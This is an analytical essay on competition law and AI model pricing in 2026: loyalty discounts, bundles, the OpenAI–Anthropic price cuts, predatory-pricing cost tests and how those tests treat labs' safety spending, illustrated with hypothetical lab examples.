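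Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption against loyalty rebates survived the Intel ruling. Steptoe's *Our take on Intel’s billion dollar fine overturned* treats it as dead, while Norton Rose Fulbright's *Intel judgment more than one way to skin a rebate* says the wording leaves room for debate. The Commission has kept a version of it in the new guidelines, which Freshfields criticises as not being a neutral summary of the case law. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) calls the presumption "rather soft" because the dominant firm can rebut it with evidence.

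The presumption covers discounts given to customers for buying all or most of what they need from the dominant firm, and a 75% share has been enough to trigger it. For other discounts, the Commission normally takes the price of the units that rivals could compete to supply and compares it with two cost thresholds, much as it does for predatory pricing. If the discount fails this test, the Commission then considers how strong the firm is, how much of the market the discount covers and how long it lasts.

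The wording of an offer can therefore matter a great deal. A discount for buying "all your needs" falls under the presumption, but the Commission would treat a discount for buying "100 units" as exclusive only if it had evidence that the seller intended it to be. If the customer later needs 130 units, it can buy the extra 30 from a rival and keep the 100-unit discount, but it would lose an "all your needs" discount on every unit. In a market growing as fast as AI, share-based discounts could keep rivals from winning most of the new business.

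### Discounts in the AI market

Most of the discounts that labs advertise seem to reflect ordinary cost savings. In 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced batch processing at half the normal price for work that could wait up to 24 hours. These jobs can run on chips that would otherwise be idle, and a customer of any size can use the service without promising future business. A rival would have little basis for an antitrust complaint unless the price were below cost.

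Reserved capacity commits the customer more firmly. The customer pays for a fixed amount of computing power, often for a month or a year, whether or not it uses all of it. Microsoft and Amazon have both sold access to AI models this way. The provider gets steady use of expensive chips, and the customer gets reliable speed. But once the customer has paid, another query on its reserved capacity costs nothing extra, so a rival can hardly win that work at any price until the reservation is full or expires.

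Cloud companies also give lower rates to customers that commit to spending a set amount in total. Suppose a customer has promised to spend $10 million in a year, must pay any shortfall, and is on course to spend only $9 million. If AI models count towards the total, the first $1 million it spends on them through that cloud is effectively free. A lab that sells only directly to customers can't match this. But the large clouds resell models from several labs, so the commitment may protect the cloud company more than any one lab.

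A bundle of cloud services and AI models could be even harder to compete with. Suppose a customer buys $20 million of cloud services and $2 million of model use, and the provider takes 5% off both, or $1.1 million, if the customer buys them together. To match the bundle, a lab that sells only models would have to offer the $2 million of model use for $0.9 million, a 55% discount.

Even this bundle could pass the *PeaceHealth* test. If the provider made its own model and could serve it for 15% of the list price, as Anthropic's 85% gross margin roughly implies, its variable cost would be only $0.3 million. A provider that resold another lab's model would have to pay that lab, so its variable cost would be much higher and the bundle might fail. The bundle might also fail in Europe, where the upper threshold includes the cost of developing the model.

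Large customers negotiate their contracts in private, so outsiders generally can't tell whether a lab ties discounts to the share of a customer's spending it receives. A lab could also tie a reward other than money to that share, such as early access to new models. The Commission treats early access to a technology as comparable to a discount, and such access might be worth more than 15% off to a company that depends on having the newest model.

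### How the discounts could change safety spending

Any effect of these discounts on safety spending is again an inference from how labs' costs behave. The simplest effect comes from volume, because a lab that sells fewer units has a higher fixed safety cost per unit. Suppose two labs each sell a million units a month. The careful one spends $0.6 million a month on fixed safety costs, or $0.60 a unit, and the other spends $0.3 million, or $0.30 a unit. If the less careful lab uses a loyalty discount to win 400,000 units from the careful one, its safety cost falls to about $0.21 a unit, while the careful lab's rises to $1.00. The careful lab would have to cut its safety research by 40% to get back to $0.60 a unit.

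The lab wouldn't necessarily make that cut. Fixed costs don't affect the cost of serving the next customer, and a well-funded lab could cover them for years. A lab short of computing power might also replace the lost customers quickly. The danger is greater for a small lab near the minimum size it needs to survive, as ZF Meritor was. This kind of discount could also favor the careful lab, because it helps whichever lab has customers that can't easily leave.

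The as-efficient competitor test can also disadvantage rivals that spend more on safety, because it uses the dominant firm's costs. Suppose the customer in the worked example could move 55 units, so that a rival would have to charge about $7.27. A rival with costs of $7 could match that price, and the discount would pass the test. A rival that spent an extra $0.50 a unit on monitoring for misuse would have costs of $7.50 and lose money. Under the test, its extra safety spending would count as inefficiency. The *PeaceHealth* test works the same way. The Commission accepts that even a less efficient competitor can sometimes put useful pressure on a dominant firm, so European law leaves some room to protect such a rival. However, a court would still have to be persuaded that the extra spending bought something worth protecting.

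A dominant lab would also struggle to defend a harmful discount by saying that the profits pay for safety research. White & Case notes that under the guidelines, higher profits don't count as an efficiency merely because they allow more research spending. The lab would need to show a direct link between the discount and a benefit to customers. This seems sensible, because a lab might spend only a small share of its extra income on safety.

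Discounts can also weaken the pressure on a lab after a safety failure. Suppose the customer with 40 movable units learns that the incumbent's model has leaked another client's data, and a safer rival offers those units at $8 each. If the incumbent simply charged $8.50 a unit, moving them would save the customer $20. Under the loyalty discount, moving them would raise the customer's total bill from $850 to $920, so it would move only if the added safety were worth at least $70. If it had also prepaid for a year of capacity, it might wait for the contract to run out. The discount matters less when the harm falls on people other than the customers, because customers then have little reason to leave even without it.

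Long commitments could also help safety. A lab whose customers have committed to a year of spending loses less by delaying a release for four more weeks of testing. A large customer can also ask for security tests, or a right to leave after a serious incident, in return for its commitment. Those terms, which are rarely public, probably determine whether the committed revenue makes a lab more careful or more complacent.

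## Are AI labs selling below cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of many of their models between July and September 2026, in one case by 80%. Cuts that large could mean that the labs now sell at a loss, or that their earlier prices were far above cost. Selling at a loss is usually lawful unless the seller has market power.

### The price war of 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) traces the cuts through the labs' own announcements. The labs charge different rates per million tokens for input (the text a customer sends), output (the text the model writes) and cached input (text the model has already processed and can reuse).

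| Date in 2026 | Change | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model | $1 → $0.20 | $6 → $1.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 |
| August 21 | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $5 → $4 | $30 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.40 |
| September 1 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 follows Fable 5 | $10, unchanged | $50, unchanged | $1 → $0.25 |
| September 22 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol follows GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 → $2 | $20 → $10 | $0.40 → $0.20 |
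| September 22 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 follows Opus 5 | $5 → $4 | $25 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows GPT-6 Sol | $2, unchanged | $10, unchanged | $0.20 → $0.10 |

Anthropic also made the launch discount on its mid-priced Sonnet 5 permanent in August, and OpenAI released a new version of Luna in September at half the old price or less. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 and promoted it as cheaper and faster to run, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

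The price of cached input matters most for coding agents, which reread the whole conversation at each step of a task. Woolf takes cached input to be 96–99% of the cost of such work, and concludes that Fable 5.1 was 70–75% cheaper to use than Fable 5. That estimate is probably too high. If 97% of the tokens are cached, 2% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens cost $1.67 on Fable 5 and $0.94 on Fable 5.1. The saving is 44%, because output costs much more per token than cached input. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic claims a saving of about 25% for typical workloads.

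### Why did prices fall?

The labs may have cut prices because their models became cheaper to run, because customers were leaving for open models, or because they were willing to lose money to gain market share. All three explanations can be partly true, since competition normally forces a company to pass its savings on to customers.

The evidence for lower costs comes mainly from Anthropic. When it launched Opus 5.5, the company said the model needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. Its prospectus attributes the September reductions to both lower prices and improved efficiency, and says they were made "while preserving our margins". Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this claim deserves more weight than an advertisement. The claim is also plausible given Anthropic's earlier margins. At the 85% gross margin of early 2026,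 $100 of Claude use cost Anthropic about $15 to serve. If the company had cut the price to $60 with no gain in efficiency, its margin would still have been 75%.

Pressure from open models is also well documented. In June, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the startup Detail had moved 90% of its work from Claude and Google's Gemini to custom models and a Chinese family of models. Another startup, Lindy, found that a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek handled its email tasks as well as Anthropic's Sonnet at a tenth of the cost. DeepSeek's share of usage on Vercel, the developer platform, rose from 1% in April to 17% in May. A chart that OpenAI published with the Luna price cut is further evidence, since Woolf notes that at its old price Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

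The price cuts fit this explanation. The labs' most capable models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, still cost $10 for input and $50 for output, and the deepest cut was to a small model. Researchers cited by Hindustan Times estimate that the best closed models are four to six months ahead of open ones, so open models should compete most with the labs' cheaper models.

OpenAI was also considering price cuts in June to take business from Anthropic, and expected Anthropic to do the same, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic*. It thought it could afford a price war because it had secured computing power for far less than current prices. Considering these cuts shows that OpenAI wanted a larger market share, but a company with lower costs can win customers without selling below cost. So far neither lab has followed its low prices with higher ones. OpenAI's three-month discount on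 Sol had run for only a month when a new model arrived at half the discounted price.

The 80% cut to Luna is the hardest to explain by efficiency. Judging by its 2025 accounts, OpenAI spent about 57 cents serving customers for every dollar of revenue. If Luna had been an average product, $100 of use would have cost $57 to serve, and customers would have paid $20 for it after the cut. To break even, OpenAI would have needed to lower its serving cost by 65% in the five weeks after launch, which seems unlikely. More likely, Luna's original price was far above cost, because small models are cheap to run. In April, DeepSeek was selling its own small model, V4 Flash, for $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. But Luna's size and serving cost aren't public, so OpenAI could still be selling it at a loss.

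Outsiders' estimates don't settle whether a lab is selling below cost. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook, a financial data company, used computing data to estimate the lab's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44%. The prospectus then showed about 85% for the first half of the year. The two figures may rest on different definitions of gross margin, but a rival that based a lawsuit on PitchBook's estimate could have overstated Anthropic's serving costs more than threefold.

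### How a lab can lose billions on prices above cost

Much of the enormous losses that AI labs report has nothing to do with prices, so the losses don't prove that labs are selling below cost. Both companies raised money through instruments that investors could convert into shares or similar interests. When a company's value rises, so does the value of what it owes these investors, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

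| $ billion | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 33.2 | 13.1 |
| Operating loss | 0.6 | 1.3 | about 21 |
| Non-cash revaluation charge | 21.9 | 94.3 | about 30 |
| Net loss | 23.3 | 104.0 | about 39 |

The Anthropic figures are from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. OpenAI's net loss and revaluation charge are from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?*, and the other OpenAI figures are from the accounts that Jacobs reported.

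The operating loss is more relevant, but it still doesn't show that a lab prices below average variable cost. OpenAI's 2025 revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by about $5.6 billion, so serving fewer customers would have made its loss bigger. The loss was large because OpenAI spent more than three times that amount on research and development.

Under a less favourable estimate, OpenAI's prices would still be above average variable cost, though not by much. ITWeb's *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* cites a consultancy that puts the company's adjusted gross margin at 33% in 2025, down from 40% the year before, and says that Microsoft takes a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. Adding Microsoft's share to the serving costs brings variable costs to 87 cents per dollar of revenue. Because this is an average, individual products could still lose money.

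Anthropic's revenue exceeds its variable costs by a wider margin. In the third quarter, its revenue was 1.72 times its total spending on computing, including training and research, so computing took about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Partner fees and marketing took about another 19 cents in the first half of the year. Even counting all computing as a cost of serving customers, the total is about 77 cents. So no reasonable way of dividing up the computing bill puts Anthropic's prices as a whole below average variable cost.

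Anthropic is close to breaking even when development costs are included. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributes the change to renting $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice and to $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. The donations aren't a cost of providing Claude, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about 8% of revenue. Price cuts explain little of the change, since Anthropic estimates that they reduced its revenue by about $600 million. But Opus 5.5 was on sale for only nine days of that quarter, so the fourth-quarter results will be a better test.

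The clearest known case of a lab selling below average variable cost is Anthropic in 2024. Its gross margin that year was minus 94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, so it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar from paying customers. It was then a small challenger to OpenAI, and even Areeda and Turner would have let a newcomer sell at a loss to introduce its product. Anthropic's margin later recovered while AI prices were falling, so the improvement came from cheaper serving and better use of its chips, not from raising prices to recoup its losses.

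Two things could make Anthropic's true costs higher than its accounts suggest. First, the cloud companies that sell it computing power also own shares in it, and they might charge it less than they would charge an unrelated customer. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticizes the company for not revealing how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft or how much it earns through each, although their marketplaces bring in more than 40% of its revenue. Second, serving an extra customer currently costs more than serving the average one, because computing power rented at short notice is much more expensive than power booked years ahead. The European Commission's measure, average avoidable cost, could capture this extra expense.

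Over the next few years, long-term contracts for computing could lower the legal price floor just when a price war was doing the most damage. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due by the end of September 2027, Observer reports. Four quarters like its last one would bring in about $68 billion. Once a lab has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, answering another query on an idle chip costs it almost nothing. If demand disappointed, the lab would gain by selling that capacity at nearly any price. An American court that treated the chip payments as a fixed cost might well find such a price lawful.

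### Subscriptions, free access and one-dollar contracts

A lab whose prices cover its costs on average may still sell some products at a loss. Flat-rate subscriptions seem especially likely to lose money, because customers pay the same however much they use. The Decoder reports that work covered by a $200 monthly subscription can cost customers several thousand dollars, or even tens of thousands, at per-token prices.

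However, the metered price is not the lab's cost. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 and uses Claude as much as a metered customer who pays $5,000. If Anthropic's margin on the metered price is 85%, serving that subscriber costs $750 and Anthropic loses $550. A light subscriber who uses $200 worth costs $30 to serve and leaves $170, so four light subscribers cover the loss on one heavy one. It would take about 17 light subscribers to cover the loss on someone who used $20,000 worth, which is why labs set usage limits.

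Subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, they brought in about $3.4 billion, more than the $2.38 billion Anthropic spent on serving all its paying customers. Subscriptions as a whole would then have covered their serving costs. A court would probably look at the whole product rather than its heaviest users, so a predation claim over Claude subscriptions would be weak. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures.

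Companies that build software on a lab's models may have a better complaint. A small firm that pays metered prices for Claude can't match a $200 subscription to Anthropic's own coding tool if a customer uses $5,000 worth of tokens. European law calls this a margin squeeze and can treat it as an abuse by a dominant firm even when the subscription is profitable. The U.S. Supreme Court largely rejected the theory in *linkLine* (2009). The squeeze also depends on the small firm having no other supplier. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

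Free access is below cost by definition. Tom's Hardware estimates that it cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, or about 4% of revenue. The figure for OpenAI is probably much larger, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Free versions are a common way to attract paying customers, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so free users may eventually bring in enough revenue to cover their cost. Still, a new chatbot company without rich investors would struggle to compete with a free product.

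The labs offered their steepest discounts to the US government. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the $1 price within days, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. If an agency had 10,000 staff and each used $1 of computing power a month, serving it for a year would cost the lab $120,000, against revenue of $1 or less.

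These offers come closest to the classic pattern of a low price followed by a higher one. An agency that spends a year building its procedures around one model may pay a lot to keep it. But several labs made nearly the same offer, and each can bid when the others' contracts end, which limits what any of them can charge. The firms most likely to have suffered are smaller suppliers that couldn't afford to give their products away.

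### Is any lab dominant?

Market shares in AI depend heavily on what one counts. Anthropic receives nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel. If Vercel were its own market, that share would be enough for a European court to presume dominance, but open models process most of the text there. Vercel mostly serves software developers, so neither measure describes the whole industry. Among chatbots for the public, OpenAI is the company most likely to count as dominant, although Sacra reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August.

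Business customers can switch between AI labs, which is evidence against any lab being dominant in that market. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company earned in the third quarter alone. Its quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals'. However, customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before, which suggests they weren't all about to leave.

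Whether a lab could become dominant depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. The hypothetical lab from earlier has variable costs of $2 a unit and fixed costs of $2.4 million a month. On costs alone, a single lab looks better, because it could supply two million units a month for $6.4 million, while two such labs that each supplied half would spend $8.8 million.

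That calculation assumes that both labs would sell the same thing, but one model is often better at coding and another at something else, and buyers gain from having both. The calculation also assumes that a lab must spend the full fixed cost to enter the market, when a follower can spend much less than the leader. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, Yeni Şafak reports, and the Chinese lab Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Opus 5.5. A shortage of chips also holds the leaders back.

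One reason to expect concentration is the cost of staying in front. Very few companies could sign $900 billion of computing contracts, and Anthropic expects to raise about $84.6 billion more from its share sale and a related private placement. A long price war would be hardest on labs without such funding. AI could also begin to speed up its own development, and a small lead might then grow instead of disappearing within a few months. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's plan depends on this speedup, and the company would lose to its rivals without it. Rijo reports that Anthropic says in the amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

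For now, the evidence suggests that no lab dominates the sale of AI models to businesses. As long as the four-month gap stays small, a lab that drove out a competitor would soon face another and would have little chance to recover its losses. If the gap grew to two years, a lab could raise its prices for long enough to make predatory pricing profitable.

### What would happen to a predatory-pricing claim?

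An American plaintiff would currently struggle on every point. It would have to show that a lab priced a particular product below cost, and the public figures don't establish that for any of the metered models. It would also have to explain how the lab could later charge high prices while DeepSeek and Moonshot give their models away for anyone to run. A European plaintiff would first have to show that the lab was dominant. OpenAI's 2025 prices were far below average total cost, counting that year's research in full, so a European case against it could depend on what its executives wrote about Anthropic when they planned its price cuts.

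California's broader statute is the easiest to invoke, but a rival would still have to prove the lab's purpose. OpenAI could defend Luna's price by arguing that it was meeting DeepSeek's price in good faith.

As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have brought a predatory-pricing claim against an AI lab. The best-known antitrust suit against one is the case that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against Apple and OpenAI in 2025, which is about ChatGPT's exclusive place on the iPhone.

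## Does a price above cost leave room for safety spending?

Based on published figures, the big labs' prices appear to be, on average, above average variable cost, so most American courts would not find them predatory. But a price can pass that test without bringing in enough to pay for a lab's safety work. Whether it brings in enough depends on which costs the test includes and whose costs they are.

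### Two labs with different safety bills

Two hypothetical labs each sell one billion units a year, where a unit is a million tokens. Both pay $2.00 a unit for inference and $2 billion a year for training. The careful lab also spends $0.20 a unit on monitoring for misuse and $0.6 billion a year on fixed safety work, such as alignment research and testing before release. Its rival does no monitoring and spends $0.1 billion a year on fixed safety work. The table shows each lab's yearly results, assuming it sells one billion units at every price.

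| | Careful lab | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, per unit | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Monitoring, per unit | $0.20 | none |
| **Average variable cost** | **$2.20** | **$2.00** |
| Training, per unit | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Fixed safety work, per unit | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| **Full cost** | **$4.80** | **$4.10** |
| Yearly result at a price of $2.10 | −$2.7 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| Yearly result at $4.20 | −$0.6 billion | +$0.1 billion |
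| Yearly result at $4.80 | zero | +$0.7 billion |

If the rival charges $2.10, its price is above its own average variable cost but below the careful lab's. At that price, the careful lab would lose ten cents on every unit, before paying for training or research. Most American courts would find the price lawful even if the rival were a monopolist. In Europe it would be predatory only if it was part of a plan against competitors. But the rival loses $2 billion a year at this price, so it needs enough money to cover those losses for as long as it keeps the price there.

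A price of $4.20 is more worrying because it covers all of the rival's costs, so the rival can charge it indefinitely. Neither American nor European law would treat it as predatory. If the careful lab matches the price, it loses $0.60 a unit, and its total loss equals its entire fixed safety budget.

The careful lab would keep selling its current model at $4.20, because each sale still brings in $2.00 more than it costs to serve. The International Competition Network's *Unilateral Conduct Workbook* (2018), a handbook for competition authorities, reports that some people oppose counting development costs for this reason. An equally efficient rival that has already paid for its research has no reason to leave the market while the price exceeds marginal cost. This is less reassuring in AI, where a lab may replace its models twice a year. The careful lab would soon have to decide whether to spend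 another $2.6 billion a year to earn $2.0 billion.

The lab could close the gap in several ways. It could keep charging $4.80 if customers would pay the extra $0.60 for a safer model. It could charge $4.20 and try to grow to 1.3 billion units, where it would break even. Or it could switch off its monitors and cut its fixed safety spending from $0.6 billion to $0.2 billion. Pricing law does not affect which of these it chooses.

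The European Commission has acknowledged that a company can pass a cost test and still be unable to stay in business. In the Intel case, it argued that a company must cover at least its total costs to survive in the long run. Yet it compared Intel's rebates with average avoidable cost, a lower threshold that it called conservative, according to Compass Lexecon's *Navigating potential inconsistencies in assessments of pricing incentives*.

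### Which safety costs does each test count?

Competition agencies surveyed by the International Competition Network cited average variable cost most often, and a growing number used average avoidable cost. Both measures leave out most fixed costs. The European Commission's definitions of cost have no separate category for safety or compliance, so a lab would have to fit its safety costs into the general categories. No court appears to have done this yet, and the table shows one plausible way to do it.

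| Safety cost | Average variable cost | Average avoidable cost | Long-run average incremental cost | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitors run on each query | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who review reports of misuse | Depends on the period | If hired for the extra sales | Yes | Yes |
| Testing one model before release | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Research that serves every model | No | No | Mostly not | Yes |
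| Revenue lost by delaying a release | No | No | No | No |

Whether the pay of staff who review misuse is a fixed or variable cost depends on the period considered. A lab can't change the size of that team much during a one-month promotion, so their pay is a fixed cost. Over a two-year price campaign, it would hire more people as use grew, so their pay would be a variable cost. The International Competition Network says a common approach is to use the period the low prices lasted. It also warns against relying on the labels in a firm's accounts, which serve other purposes.

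Average avoidable cost also includes fixed costs that a firm took on only to make the extra sales, which Hovenkamp thinks is correct (*Section 2 Symposium*). A safety cost could decide a case under this measure. Suppose the rival's price of $2.10 brings in another 500 million units, and it hires a $75 million team to deal with the additional misuse. Each extra unit then costs $2.15, so the price is below average avoidable cost. If the rival hires nobody, each extra unit costs $2.00 and the same price passes. Cost tests count only what a lab actually spends, so a lab that neglects safety also lowers its legal price floor.

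Research is harder to classify, because long-run average incremental cost includes only what the firm spends because of a particular product. The European Commission gives the example of a shop that sells books and electronic devices. If it sold only books, it would still pay its managing director, but it would need less floor space and fewer checkouts. Part of the cost of the space and checkouts therefore belongs to the devices, even if the accounts list it as shared. By the same reasoning, the cost of testing one model for dangerous abilities belongs to that model. Research into making models in general more trustworthy would mostly go ahead without that model, so most of its cost does not.

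Suppose the careful lab also sells other products, and $0.4 billion of its safety work is general research that it would do anyway. Its long-run average incremental cost is then $4.40 instead of $4.80. A price of $4.50 would be above that measure but would contribute only $0.1 billion to the general research, so revenue from the other products would have to cover the remaining $0.3 billion.

Some research on one product also benefits others. In the Qualcomm case, the EU's General Court found that the Commission had calculated the cost of the cheap chips properly, including by allowing for benefits to Qualcomm's other chips, according to Clifford Chance (2024). If a lab developed a safety technique for one model and reused it in the next three, the Commission might likewise assign part of the cost to the later models, which would lower the price floor for the first. Stibbe's *Qualcomm falls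 prey to EU court's predatory pricing ruling* notes the General Court's explanation that long-run average incremental cost can never exceed average total cost. A company that sets its price between the two can therefore avoid liability in a case based on long-run average incremental cost.

Economists count a reasonable return on shareholders' money as a cost, although ordinary accounts don't. The Commission also includes the cost of capital in long-run average incremental cost. If the rival's investors need a return of 10% a year on the $2.1 billion it spends on training and fixed safety work, its full cost rises from $4.10 to $4.31 a unit, which is above its price of $4.20.

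None of these measures includes what a lab gives up when it delays a release for more testing. Losing four weeks of sales at $4.80 would cost the careful lab about $0.2 billion in margin, a third of its yearly budget for fixed safety work. It would probably lose less, because it could keep selling the previous model.

### Why the careful lab counts as inefficient

A court that compares a dominant firm's price with that firm's own costs is also deciding which competitors to protect. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court observed in the Qualcomm case that this comparison already includes an as-efficient competitor analysis. If the rival is dominant and charges $4.20, a lab with the rival's costs could match that price and make ten cents a unit. The careful lab can't, so legally it is the less efficient firm. Neven (2023) writes in *The As-Efficient Competitor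 Test and Principle* that the test "takes cost as a metric for efficiency". A cost figure doesn't show whether a lab spent the money on idle chips or on a monitor that stopped someone from building a weapon.

Using the dominant firm's costs makes sense because the firm can check its own prices in advance, and because agencies don't want to protect competitors that waste money. The International Competition Network quotes the judge and scholar Richard Posner, who thought it absurd to make a dominant firm hold a "price umbrella" over less efficient newcomers.

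Posner's argument works best when firms bear the full cost of what they sell. Part of the careful lab's extra spending prevents harm to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and its rival doesn't pay for the harm it fails to prevent. CentroCompetencia describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a company may want to make a more sustainable product but fear that its competitors will undercut it.

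The careful lab is truly inefficient only if its safety work prevents less than $0.70 of harm a unit, the difference between the two labs' own full costs. Suppose that misuse costs outsiders $1.00 for each unit the rival sells, but only $0.10 for each unit the careful lab sells. Including that harm, a unit costs $4.90 from the careful lab and $5.10 from the rival, so the cost test would favour the wrong firm. But if the safety work prevented only $0.30 of harm a unit, the rival would still be cheaper and should win the business. No one can yet measure the harm from a million tokens well enough to tell which case describes a real lab, and some of what labs call safety work may prevent very little harm.

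Environmental lawyers have noticed the same weakness. Holmes (2020), in *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law*, suggests that a price might count as predatory if it doesn't cover the "true" costs of production, but thinks regulation may be a better way to deal with environmental damage. Ahuja and Aggarwal, two law students writing in *The Competition and Commercial Law Review*, would ignore any inefficiency caused by a firm's efforts to be sustainable.

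Safety spending can also raise the lowest price a firm can lawfully charge. If the careful lab were dominant in Europe and charged $4.20, its price would be below its average total cost, and the Commission could find the price predatory based on an email about driving out a competitor. A dominant firm with the rival's costs could charge $4.20 and send the same email without risking that finding. Under the average-variable-cost test that most American courts use, the careful lab's price floor would be $2.20, compared with $2.00 for its rival.

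European law forbids dominant firms from charging unfairly high prices, so a dominant lab that charged more to pay for safety might face a complaint. Holmes argues that a firm should be able to defend a high price on the ground that it covers environmental costs, and a lab could try the same defence for safety costs.

Some authorities make allowances for competitors that are "not yet as efficient" but could catch up once they grow. This would help the careful lab more with its fixed safety costs than with its monitoring. If both labs grew to ten billion units a year and their fixed costs stayed the same, the difference between their full costs would fall from $0.70 a unit to $0.25. Monitoring would account for $0.20 of the remaining $0.25.

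The careful lab may also do better if it complains about something other than price. In cases about exclusion by other means, the European Commission accepts that efficiency can include quality and innovation, which comparisons of price and cost capture poorly. Its definition of quality includes a product's security and privacy protection but doesn't mention harm to outsiders. A monitor that protects customers' data would therefore fit the definition more easily than one that stops someone from designing a weapon.

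*Predatory Pricing* (Edlin, 2018) goes further and proposes dropping the comparison with an equally efficient competitor, because that comparison ignores what customers gain from less efficient competitors. Under this approach, a plaintiff could instead show that the low-pricing firm had given up profit. Suppose the rival cuts its price from $5.00 to $4.20 and its sales rise from 1.0 billion to 1.2 billion units. Its revenue less inference costs falls from $3.00 billion to $2.64 billion, so it has given up $0.36 billion in profit, even though $4.20 is still above its full cost of $3.75 a unit at the higher volume. The careful lab could make this argument whatever its own costs were, but it would still have to show that the rival was likely to recoup the profit it gave up.

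However, a firm's profits also fall when a competitor takes its customers, and Edlin admits that the two effects can be hard to separate. A federal appeals court rejected a test of this kind in the American Airlines case. The International Competition Network adds that an authority would have to estimate what the firm would have earned at another price, which is much more speculative than measuring its costs.

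### How much does the safe harbour matter?

The above-cost safe harbour limits a firm's liability but doesn't set its prices. The rival charges $4.20 to win customers. Several labs with no market power could compete the price down to the same level without predatory pricing law applying. The careful lab's problem would then be just as serious, and changing the cost test wouldn't solve it.

American and European rules on predatory pricing apply only to a firm that has market power or, in American law, is close to gaining it. No lab currently seems to dominate the sale of AI models to businesses, so moving the cost threshold would probably change little. California's statute doesn't require market power, but it would allow the $4.20 price because the rival's full cost is $4.10. The safe harbour would matter more if a lab with low safety costs outcompeted its more careful rivals and became dominant.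 Its low safety spending would then be part of the cost advantage that the law protects. No one has observed this sequence of events in AI.

Investors could also cover the careful lab's shortfall of $0.6 billion a year. They have paid for far larger losses, as OpenAI's 2025 accounts show. But investors generally expect a return, which safety work can offer if it attracts cautious customers or prevents an accident that would damage the company. They have much less reason to pay for work that protects only outsiders. They might still be patient if they expected the lab's sales to grow by 30%, because the shortfall would then disappear at the current price. If the rival also grew and cut its price again, the shortfall could last as long as the difference in safety spending did.

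A higher price wouldn't necessarily pay for more safety work either. If a rule kept both labs at $4.80 and sales didn't fall, customers would pay $1.2 billion a year more than at $4.20. Half would go to the careful lab and cover its shortfall. The other half would go to the rival, which could spend it however it liked. If the rival split the money the way it splits its current fixed spending, about $29 million would go to safety and $571 million to training.

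The careful lab wouldn't have to spend its half on safety either. The higher price makes its safety work affordable, but cutting that work to the rival's level would save the lab $0.7 billion a year whether the price was $4.20 or $4.80.

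## Does price competition weaken the incentive to make models safe?

A lab has a commercial reason to keep paying for safety work only if it would lose more from cutting that work, through lost customers, lawsuits or lower fees, than it would save. Economists have studied this incentive since the 1970s, and two recent economic models apply it to AI, but all of this work is theoretical.

### Which customers decide how safe a product is?

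In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a firm with market power chooses quality to suit its marginal customer, the one only just willing to buy. If it improves its product and wants to keep selling the same amount, it can raise the price only by what that customer would pay for the improvement. But the total benefit to customers depends on what the average customer would pay.

A lab with market power can provide too little quality or too much, because it responds to how much the marginal customer values quality, not the average customer. Suppose a safety filter costs $0.10 a unit and the average customer values it at $0.30, but the marginal customer is a hobbyist who values it at $0.05. The lab would lose $0.05 a unit by adding the filter, even though it is worth three times its cost to the average customer. If the marginal customer were instead a hospital that valued a filter at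 $0.50, the lab would add it even if it cost $0.40 and the average customer valued it at only $0.30.

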